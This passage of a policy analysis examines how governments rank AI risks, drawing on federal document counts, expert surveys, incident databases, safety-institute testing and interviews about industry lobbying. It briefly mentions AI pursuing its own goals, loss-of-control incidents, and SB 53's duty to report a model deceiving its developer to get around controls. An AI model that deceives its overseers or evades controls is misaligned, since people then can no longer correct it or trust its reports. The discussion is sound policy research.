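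Officials talked a lot about ethics but made few proposals, possibly because they had no workable remedy or found the available remedies unacceptable. Schiff takes both explanations from Kingdon's multiple streams framework. NIST and the Commerce Department wrote in 2019 that stakeholders agreed ethics should shape AI standards, but that "it is not clear how that should be done". Many documents proposed training workers, but very few proposed a stronger safety net or redistributive taxes. A third possible explanation is that each agency kept to its usual business. The road safety agency could work on crashes of self-driving cars, but had no obvious way to reduce inequality.

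The documents fit all three explanations but can't show which mattered most. Schiff also coded the documents alone, and the government had chosen which ones to put on the website.

### Congress and the public on Twitter

Strategy documents don't show whom agencies or Congress were listening to. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for public influence in 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, all sent between 2017 and 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to identify tweets about innovation, ethics and international competition, then used a time-series model to estimate how many more tweets Congress sent in weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher.

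| Subject | Congress's weekly baseline | Extra tweets from Congress | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | +1.49 | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | +0.46 | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | +0.26 | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | +0.03 | +3.7% | 0.733 |

Public attention predicted congressional attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but not to ethics or competition. In the other direction, a similar rise in tweets from Congress was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets. A second model, of effects over the following two weeks, produced much the same pattern.

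The public may have influenced Congress as much on ethics as on innovation, even though the model detected an effect only on innovation. There may have been too few congressional tweets for the model to detect one on ethics. The two estimates differ by 0.20 tweets a week, which is less than the standard error of that difference, about 0.26 if the estimates are independent. Schiff also warns against reading any of the results as firm evidence of causation, since an outside event could have prompted both groups to tweet.

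Ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half of them in three years, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. People who used the hashtag #AI probably differed from the academics and campaigners who worked on AI ethics, so those specialists may have reached Congress in other ways. Either way, legislators can start paying attention to a present harm without a matching surge of interest among the online public.

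### Counting risks in 684 federal documents

Both of Schiff's studies end before ChatGPT's release. A larger and more recent count uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive aims to include all federal laws and regulations since 2020, proposed or enacted, that deal directly with AI. It generally leaves out broad laws that aren't specifically about AI, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but guidance on applying that Act to discriminatory AI would qualify.

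Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogues AI risks, used a language model to classify the archive. For the pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best, and they then used it to classify about 1,000 documents.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the 684 US federal documents in this set whose latest major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Each document had a score from 1 to 3 for each of 24 risks and 14 economic sectors. For risks, a 1 meant no mention, a 2 meant a few sentences at most with no specific measures, and a 3 required explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

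Breadth of coverage is the share of the 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those mentioning it that cover it in substance (a score of 3). For example, 87 documents mention discrimination and 37 of them cover it in substance, so its breadth is 12.7% and its depth is 42.5%.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | In substance | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
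| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
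| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | – |

The thinly covered risks include present harms, such as data centres' heavy energy use and employers' use of AI in ways that can make jobs worse. They also include frontier risks, such as AI that pursues its own goals and some multi-agent risks, in which many AI systems interact and cause failures that none would cause alone. AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that deserve protection, fits neither group. The better-covered risks are just as mixed. Fraud, a present harm, gets slightly more coverage than dangerous capabilities, a frontier risk.

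Something other than the division between present and future must therefore explain much of the pattern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, looking at the whole archive, suggests that coverage may reflect how mature a topic is and whether legal or technical frameworks for it already exist. Officials have dealt with computer security for decades and can copy rules from one field to another, but they have no comparable rules to copy for the interactions of a million AI agents. Schiff's point about workable remedies would imply the same.

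Official documents mention the security of AI systems far more often than any other risk, but only 22% of those mentions come with real measures, about half the rate for discrimination. Security still leads in absolute numbers, with 73 documents that include real measures, compared with 37 for discrimination.

### How far to trust the counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found that security was also the most common risk in the 147 AI-related enactments between January 2020 and March 2025, followed by reliability and safety. Bills that never became law could still account for part of security's lead, since members of Congress can introduce as many as they like. Most of the enactments commissioned studies, supported AI projects, brought people together or called for further rules, and few placed concrete requirements on AI systems.

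The archive's totals still overstate military and security subjects because of how it counts laws. Most of the 147 documents came from the annual defence authorisation acts, huge laws with AI provisions scattered through them. The archive splits each act into separate documents, so one act can count many times, while a long bill about a single subject may count once. The archive's labels can also mislead. Its "safety" tag covers both a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks and provisions to make sure that military systems can operate autonomously without GPS.

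The language model also introduces errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that it tended to record a risk as covered wherever a document used the language of governance. The Initiative's earlier *AI Governance Map* page warned readers not to rely on the high rank of "governance failure", because the model had not understood that category well enough. Hung and colleagues still report 267 mentions of governance failure, although their scoring rules tell the model not to count a document merely for describing how an institution works.

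Such errors matter most for rare risks. Ten wrongly classified documents would hardly affect the 332 for security, but they would be almost half of the 21 for power centralisation. The model may also have missed some mentions. The gap between 332 and 21 is too wide for a few errors to explain, but a few errors could easily change the order of the risks with 36 or 38 mentions.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) used a smaller sample and stricter scoring. It rated 21 AI governance instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for measures backed by enforcement. Economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed, which supports the finding that those subjects get little attention. The low average score of 0.64 is less informative, because an instrument that scored 3 on six risks and left the other 23 to other laws would average only 0.62.

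### What 272 experts thought most dangerous

Expert ratings give some idea of how much attention each risk deserves. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

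Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If an expert gives the five levels 10, 20, 30, 20 and 20 points, their estimated chance of catastrophe is 20%, and their average severity is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.2.

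The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies take no new measures. The last column gives Hung and colleagues' count of federal documents for each risk.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Federal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 123 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 251 |
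| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 112 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 21 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 91 |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. The five differ in severity by only a few hundredths, which is almost no help in judging which is worst. The document counts differ much more. Power centralisation has about a twelfth as many mentions as competitive dynamics, and only one document covers it in substance.

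The experts also estimated that five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. More than 100 federal documents mention two of these risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons or cyberattacks. No more than 38 mention each of the other three: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. On the experts' ratings, the clearest mismatches in federal AI documents are social and environmental, although AI that pursues its own goals also gets little coverage and had a 9% chance of catastrophe even with precautions.

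The reliability of these comparisons depends on the severity scale, which had to cover everything from deaths to lost privacy. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions. Saeri and colleagues accept that these may not be equally bad. Lasting authoritarian rule, for instance, may be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. The financial scale also had a gap between "severe" losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion. The scale did not include harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues tell readers not to treat the low ratings for AI welfare as a judgement that it is unimportant.

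The choice of experts probably raised the estimates. Some nominated themselves, and people who have spent years on a danger may worry about it more than most. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. This bias could make every number in the table too high without changing the order much, unless specialists in some fields overestimate more than those in others.

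Experts did not always worry most about the risks they rated most severe. When all of them could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may have influenced these choices, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale had missed.

Like the EPA's staff in 1987, the panel ranked dangers without ranking what anyone could do about them.

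### A divergence score for banks and fraud

Hung and colleagues combined the document counts with another part of the expert study, in which the panel rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. They rescaled the median rating *r* to a number between 0 and 1, using *v* = (*r* − 1)/4. The sector share *s* is the number of documents that mention both the risk and the sector, divided by the number that mention the risk. The attention divergence is *d* = *v* − *s*. A positive value means the sector gets less attention than its vulnerability would suggest.

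Experts gave finance and insurance a 5 for fraud, so *v* = (5 − 1)/4 = 1.0. Of the documents that mention fraud, 20% also mention finance, so *s* = 0.20 and *d* = 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80.

The divergence would be zero only if every document about fraud mentioned finance. That is an odd standard, because the fraud category also includes plagiarism by students and fake sexual images. Congress could cover financial fraud thoroughly and still have a large divergence. Hung and colleagues recognise that most pairs will have a positive score because of how divergence is defined, and they offer the scores only for ranking sectors.

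Each sector's score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared divergences. Squaring gives large divergences extra weight. With only two risks, divergences of 0.4 and 0.4 would give a score of 0.40, but 0.8 and 0 would give 0.57. Squaring also removes the sign, so a sector with more attention than its vulnerability suggests gets a higher score too.

A second version accounts for depth by replacing *s* with √(*s* × (0.1 + 0.9*q*)). Among documents that mention both the risk and the sector, *q* is the share that provide good coverage. For fraud and finance, the divergence would rise from 0.80 to 0.86 if none of these documents provided good coverage, and fall to 0.67 if half did.

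Finance has the largest divergence of any sector on breadth alone. Only 93 documents mention it, compared with 415 for national security and 392 for public administration. With depth included, finance and health care have the two largest divergences. But both sectors were heavily regulated long before modern AI, and the archive leaves out most of those rules. A bank that uses AI to mislead customers, for example, is still subject to ordinary consumer and fraud law. The scores are a good reason to check whether the older rules work for AI, but they can't show that those rules fail.

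### Signs of displacement in 2023

Hung and colleagues' totals combine six years, so they can't show whether attention to one risk displaced attention to another. The alarm over AI in 2023 offers a rough test. An open letter in March called for a pause in AI development, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If this alarm drew attention and money away from current harms, some signs should have appeared by the end of the year.

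Official action that autumn addressed both existential risk and other harms from AI. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at the end of October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress had introduced bills on workers' rights and deepfakes. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables about risks were related to existential risk. The organisers argued that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. A summit may have good reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders, so its programme is weak evidence about what governments did at home.

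Funders kept supporting work on current harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $0.33 million to $0.55 million a year. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $0.57 million over five years to $1.33 million over three. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms but did not say over what period. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, though, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the alarm began.

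Public interest also held up. Prominent critics of current AI harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring as before, and Google searches for several of them and their organisations stayed level or rose. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, a one standard deviation rise in interest in existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. For most other subjects, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The model allowed for general interest in AI but assumed that nothing else affected both kinds of search, although a news story about a chatbot could easily have affected both. Most searches for copyright also have nothing to do with AI.

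Together these signs make it very unlikely that interest in current harms collapsed, but they don't rule out a smaller loss. ChatGPT had made nearly every AI subject more prominent, so support for work on bias could have grown, but by less than it would have without the alarm. Search trends and charitable grants also don't show how a regulator assigned its staff.

### Why a low count has many possible causes

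A document can mention several risks without leaving less room for any of them. A bill can gain a line about weapons, for example, and keep its line about bias. The 24 counts for the federal documents add up to 2,628 mentions, nearly four per document. In this respect mentions resemble worry more than staff time, so even if yearly counts showed no displacement, some risks could still have displaced others in agencies' budgets.

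The missing general laws also distort the counts for some risks more than others. Civil rights law already covers much discrimination by AI, so the count of 87 documents understates what the government can do about it. Few older laws deal with an AI system that pursues its own goals, so the 38 documents on that subject are probably closer to a full account of the federal response. The raw counts therefore exaggerate how neglected present harms are compared with frontier risks. Secret documents could have the opposite effect. Hung and colleagues note that the archive may lack classified papers on national security, some of which could deal with AI-aided weapons or cyberattacks.

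Only 21 federal documents mention power centralisation, and even if that count is accurate, it does not show why there are so few. Legislators may disagree about whether power centralisation is a problem, or may think competition law deals with it. Companies may have lobbied against action. Congress may also have spent the available time on China, which is the only one of these explanations that would be crowding out.

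Finally, the counts weight every document equally, regardless of how much work it creates. A law like the Take It Down Act would add one document, no matter how many years of enforcement it requires. A section of the 2021 defence act that requires the Coast Guard to assess unmanned vessels regularly and report to Congress every two years also adds one.

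## How incident reports and access to models steer priorities

Officials can only rank the risks they know about. Much of what they know about AI comes from incident reports, which describe harm that has apparently already happened, and from test results, which show what a model can do, ideally before its developer releases it. Both sources cover some risks far better than others.

### Collections built from the news

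The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors combine reports of the same event into a single numbered incident. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 into ten groups.

| Type of harm | New incidents |
|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and impersonation | 27 |
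| Political manipulation | 25 |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Self-driving vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public authorities and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

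Atherton, who edits the database, warns that these counts don't measure how often each harm occurs. Political manipulation ranks second largely because Atherton, prompted by reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, searched local coverage for earlier cases. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 political incidents, and without them the category would fall to joint sixth. But the search also found cases that foreign media had mostly ignored, so an editor can fill gaps in press coverage as well as reproduce them.

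*How is AI harming us?* reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which also classified the federal documents, used a language model to sort a larger set of 1,600 incidents from the same database. Malicious use is the largest category, and the Initiative classifies the vast majority of it as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In an older version of its *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) adds that reports of discrimination fell in 2025. This may be because employers and police discriminated less, or because journalists shifted their coverage to deepfakes.

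The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, collects incidents automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events. Language models then pick out "incidents", in which AI led to harm, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could. Frontier risks can enter the data as hazards, but only if a news outlet has covered them. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, so a scandal that unfolds over months can count several times.

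### From a wrong medical note to a database entry

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let AI software transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The software added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, published her story in August 2026, and the AI Incident Database listed it in September as Incident 1695.

Before the mistake became a database entry, someone had to notice the false note and connect it with AI, which was easier because the clinic had asked for Green's consent. A journalist then had to hear about it and think it worth a story, and someone had to find the article and add it to the database. A patient who never reads her record won't appear there, even if the same error affects her treatment.

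Some incident reports also depend on court proceedings. On 1 October 2024, a student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. Almost two years later, after a newspaper described the indictment, the database added an incident about his reported use of ChatGPT to plan the attack.

A difference at a single step in reporting can make the less common of two harms look more common. Suppose voice cloning defrauds 1,000 people, and biased software wrongly rejects 10,000 job applicants. Of the fraud victims, 800 realise that someone has wronged them, but only 200 of the applicants do. If half of those who realise it in each group suspect AI, a tenth of their cases get into the news, and editors add half of those stories to the database, it gains 20 fraud incidents and five hiring incidents, even though the hiring software harmed ten times as many people.

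### When a count repeats the headlines

An official who reads the news and then consults a database compiled from it may believe she has two sources. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI fraud is rising. She then reads a burst of news stories, which is twice as likely if fraud is rising as it would be if fraud weren't rising, so she should raise her estimate to two in three. Next she sees a jump in the database. If she treats it as separate evidence of the same strength, she will raise her estimate again, to four in five. But if the jump comes from the same stories, it tells her nothing new and her estimate should stay at two in three.

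A database of news stories about AI incidents can make the attention a risk gets look like evidence of the risk. Kuran and Sunstein hoped that a public database of scientific information would restrain waves of alarm about risk. A database of news stories could amplify them, especially if ministers quote its totals and journalists then report what the ministers said.

The rise in recorded incidents is at least partly due to more coverage. Atherton told Booth that the rise reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. The team behind the OECD monitor found that the number of incidents rose while their share of all AI news events stayed stable, as one would expect if newspapers simply wrote more about AI. The share could also have stayed stable because AI use and AI harm grew together, so it doesn't rule out a real increase in harm.

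Incident trackers can make thin sourcing and double counting easier to spot. *AI Hacking Incidents*, an independent collection of cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI, grades the evidence for each case. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks. Only 57 had reports from two or more independent publishers, and 31 were known only through another incident database. An official who added those 31 to the other database's total would count them twice.

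The OECD says its incident monitor should provide evidence for policy discussions. It is much less clear how often officials assign staff because of incident counts, since a minister can cite a rising total to support a decision she has already made.

### Harms that never become an event

News-based trackers can only record events that happened on a particular day. The scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates individual incidents, so it does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses from AI. An older version of the Initiative's tracker listed at most three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in any year from 2015 to 2025.

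Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the AI Incident Database by hand and found that 57 of the 721 incidents it held in August 2024 involved harm or risk to workers, including warehouse injuries and unfair hiring software. Three a year since 2015 would have come to no more than 30. The MIT classification had probably put many of the others under headings such as discrimination or system failure, so an official who looked up "socioeconomic" harm would have missed harms to workers that were already in the data.

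Ledford also found that keyword searches were an unreliable way to find these cases. A search for "scheduling" returned only six incidents, all relevant, while "compensation" returned 33, of which 11 were relevant. In the OECD monitor, incidents affecting workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had produced a great deal of news. The amount of news coverage is a poor measure of how exposed actors are compared with, say, call centre staff.

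A catastrophe that has never happened has no incident reports, but the danger could be either negligible or alarming. If its chance is the same every year, four years without one would rule out only an annual chance above about 53% at the usual 95% confidence level, because at 53% the chance of four years without one is 0.47⁴, or about 5%.

Near misses could narrow that range, but companies hold most of the records. In September 2026, Marcus relayed an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies (*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, 2026). Atherton's three-month count put 11 incidents in its agents and cybersecurity group. The two totals use different definitions and cover different periods, but the gap suggests that developers see many warning signs that never reach the press.

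### Complaints and compulsory reports

Consumer complaints come directly from the people affected, so officials can learn of a harm that no journalist has covered. The FTC, for example, has a website for complaints about intimate images. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online knows that someone has harmed her and can see which platform hosts it. But a job applicant rejected by software usually doesn't know that the employer used it or that it made a mistake.

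Fraud complaints often don't mention AI, because a victim can describe the voice on the telephone without knowing whether a person or a program produced it. News reports often omit it too. Booth notes that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, because reports of a scam tend to name the platform where it circulated rather than the tool used to make it.

Compulsory reporting makes companies responsible for noticing harm. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They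 also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report such deception even if nobody gets hurt, so the state can get data about a catastrophic risk before it causes harm.

The EU AI Act covers a wider range of present harms than SB 53. It has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and for the most capable general-purpose models. The "serious incidents" that companies must report include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discrimination by hiring software might have to be reported under the EU law but not under SB 53, although a company that never checks for discrimination will have little to report.

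As Booth points out, only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet the thresholds in either law. The false note in Green's record would probably fall short of both. SB 53 also wouldn't cover 10,000 separate frauds that cost their victims $5,000 each, although together they would cost $50 million. Legislators have good reason to spare officials a flood of trivial reports, but the threshold they choose also determines which risks officials will later have statistics on.

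The Super Intelligence Force set a narrower priority in October 2026 when it said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The body has no statutory authority, but if companies comply, its members will learn more about hacking and very little about bias.

### What a test can measure

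Safety institutes can test models before any incident occurs. To test a model's cyber skills, staff can place it in a simulated network and tell it to retrieve a hidden file, and software checks whether it succeeded. The institute can give every new model the same task and plot the results over time. Tests of chemistry and biology are a little harder to score, but staff can compare a model's answers with those of experts.

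Repeated testing produces figures that ministers can use. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

To study loneliness or dependence, researchers would have to recruit people, randomly assign some to use a chatbot and follow everyone for months. If 5% of people encouraged to use a new model became dependent on a chatbot, compared with 4% of the comparison group, a study would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company might replace the model before the study ended. Effects on employment are even harder to study, because nobody can randomly assign AI to some national economies and not others. AI's effect on trust in courts or elections is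 also hard to measure, because that trust changes slowly and for many other reasons.

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, allows a rough check for measurability bias, the drift towards well-measured risks that risk scoring also encourages. It has chapters on AI agents, chemistry and biology, cyber, safeguards, loss of control, societal impacts, and open-weight models. Six of the seven rely mainly on tests of models or their safeguards, while the societal impacts chapter uses surveys and experiments on people. The report has no separate chapters on discrimination, jobs or the concentration of power.

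The institute also had different kinds of evidence for cyber risk and emotional reliance. On cyber, it could show that models' average success on apprentice-level tasks had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. On emotional reliance, it had a survey in which a third of British participants said they had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. That figure describes use at one point in time, so it can't show whether dependence is growing or whether the support helped.

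Counting chapters can't establish that measurability caused this pattern. By the time the report came out, ministers had told the institute to concentrate on security and leave bias aside. The institute has also shown that it can measure some social effects if it spends enough. It measured AI persuasion in a study of nearly 77,000 people, published in Science, but few other subjects have received that much money.

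### Seventeen days without early access

Testing also requires access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's institute has no legal power to compel companies to share their models. It relies on their goodwill, which stopped being enough in autumn 2026.

Early that September, Anthropic did not give the institute its new model Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release tests. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*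 (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The models reportedly affected included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. There is a reasonable case for this, since the government may want to repair its own computers before more people gain access to a model that can find unknown software flaws. But Britain also has computers to protect, and delayed testing leaves its officials less time to prepare.

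The request also fitted a wider effort to control who saw new models first. In June, the same office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, allowing developers to share models with the institute before release again. The report came 17 days after Politico's story, but the institute had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September.

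A gap of 17 days is too short to show up in a yearly research plan, and no public evidence suggests that the institute moved staff because of it. But it showed managers that a foreign government's request could stop a programme built around unreleased models, which gives them a reason to shift people towards work that nobody can interrupt, such as tests of open-weight models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute help build a British industry of independent testers and do more research on emerging problems, including how to identify and trace AI agents. They think less emphasis on tests before release would free up capacity, but warn against overstretching the technical staff. If the institute followed this advice, its agenda would change partly because access had become less reliable, whether or not the models had become less dangerous.

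An institute that relies on voluntary access must keep developers willing to cooperate, so it may also find security tests easier to arrange than research on users. A developer benefits when outside testers find a security flaw that it can fix before launch. It gains less from handing over months of customers' conversations for a study of emotional dependence, and it has privacy and commercial reasons to refuse.

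A law requiring companies to provide access would reduce this dependence, but it would not settle a dispute between governments. An American company could still face a British order to share a model and an American order to withhold it.

### Whether measurable risks should come first

Measurability can be a good reason to choose a risk. If staff can repeat a test after a company strengthens a safeguard, they can find out whether the change worked, and Parliament can check whether the money was well spent. A ten-year programme against chatbot dependence could cost as much without anyone learning whether it helped.

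That argument is strongest when test scores rise and fall with the actual harm. A model that breaks into a practice network that has no active defences may fail against a real company's security team, so a falling score would not necessarily mean fewer successful attacks.

It also supports spending money on better measurement. Suppose a fixed budget for cyber safeguards reliably prevents 100 units of harm. The same budget for chatbot dependence would prevent either 250 units or none, with equal probability, for an average of 125. An institute that chose cyber just because the result was certain would therefore prevent less harm on average. But if a study could first show whether the dependence programme worked, officials could fund it if it did and cyber safeguards if it didn't. They would then prevent 250 units half the time and 100 the other half, or 175 on average. The study would be worth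 paying for if it cost less than the extra 50 units were worth.

Surveys can find unreported harm by asking a random sample of people whether a scam, a fake image or a chatbot has harmed them, much as crime surveys find offences that victims never reported to the police. They work less well for harm that people don't notice. For hiring software, auditors can instead submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a detail such as the applicant's name, and compare the results. No applicant has to suspect unfair treatment, but the auditors need access to the software and permission to test it.

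Compulsory reports could give oversight bodies better information about frontier risk if they covered near misses and used common definitions. Ledford notes that AI incident trackers draw on earlier reporting systems in aviation and health care. Reports would also be more useful if companies stated how many people used a system, because 50 failures among 1,000 users call for a very different response than 50 among 100 million.

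Researchers can also borrow methods from the study of disease, as Booth says a group working with the AI Incident Database is doing. One such method, called capture-recapture, compares two lists of cases to estimate how many are on neither. Suppose one list has 100 cases, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The first list includes half of the second, which suggests that it includes half of all cases and that the total is about 200. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails if two trackers draw on the same newspapers. If they shared 64 cases instead of 40, the estimated total would fall to 125, and officials would conclude that they had already seen most of the harm. Comparing a news-based tracker with a random survey would give a much better estimate.

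## Lobbying, expert networks and who frames the problem

Companies, charities, unions and parents also lobby officials, telling them which AI risks matter most. Some of these groups pay for election advertising or for staff in government offices.

### Seventeen interviews about industry

Most contact between companies and officials is private, so researchers have had to ask the people who see it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews from January and February 2024 about industry influence on American AI policy. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with American civil society organisations and four with European ones. One of the 17 was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The researchers did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose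 AI models.

Wei showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence, asked them to add any that were missing, and asked which channels mattered most in AI policy at the time. Two researchers wrote a list of codes, the other two independently applied it to the transcripts, and the first two settled the disagreements. The researchers describe agreement as very high but give no statistic.

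| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding that shapes what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
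| Media capture | Sponsored content, shared events, friendly journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |

The interviewees' examples of agenda-setting were mostly about competition. Companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or that safety and innovation were opposites. They also ran workshops on which harms were most important. An AI ethics researcher said that the focus on generated text and images let military, police and surveillance uses go unnoticed. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details because they have statistics that officials lack.

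Academic influence is easier to check from outside. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 policy paper, had 17 authors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five had company affiliations that the 2024 paper did not disclose. An official reading that paper should have known about the affiliations, though they don't make its advice wrong.

### Influence that leaves no draft

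Suppose a government proposes that chatbot companies test their products for emotional dependence within six months, and a lobbyist gets the deadline extended to a year. Anyone can see the change by comparing the proposal with the final rule. But if a company instead spends that year persuading officials that hackers stealing models is the urgent problem, and nobody drafts a rule on dependence, there is no text to compare. Coglianese and Walters found such non-decisions hard to study.

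Shaping the agenda can have a wider effect than shaping a single rule, because keeping a subject off the agenda affects every rule that officials might have written on it. But shaping the agenda gives a company less control over the result. A company that convinces a legislature that advanced models are dangerous may end up with a licensing law it never wanted.

### What expert opinion can prove

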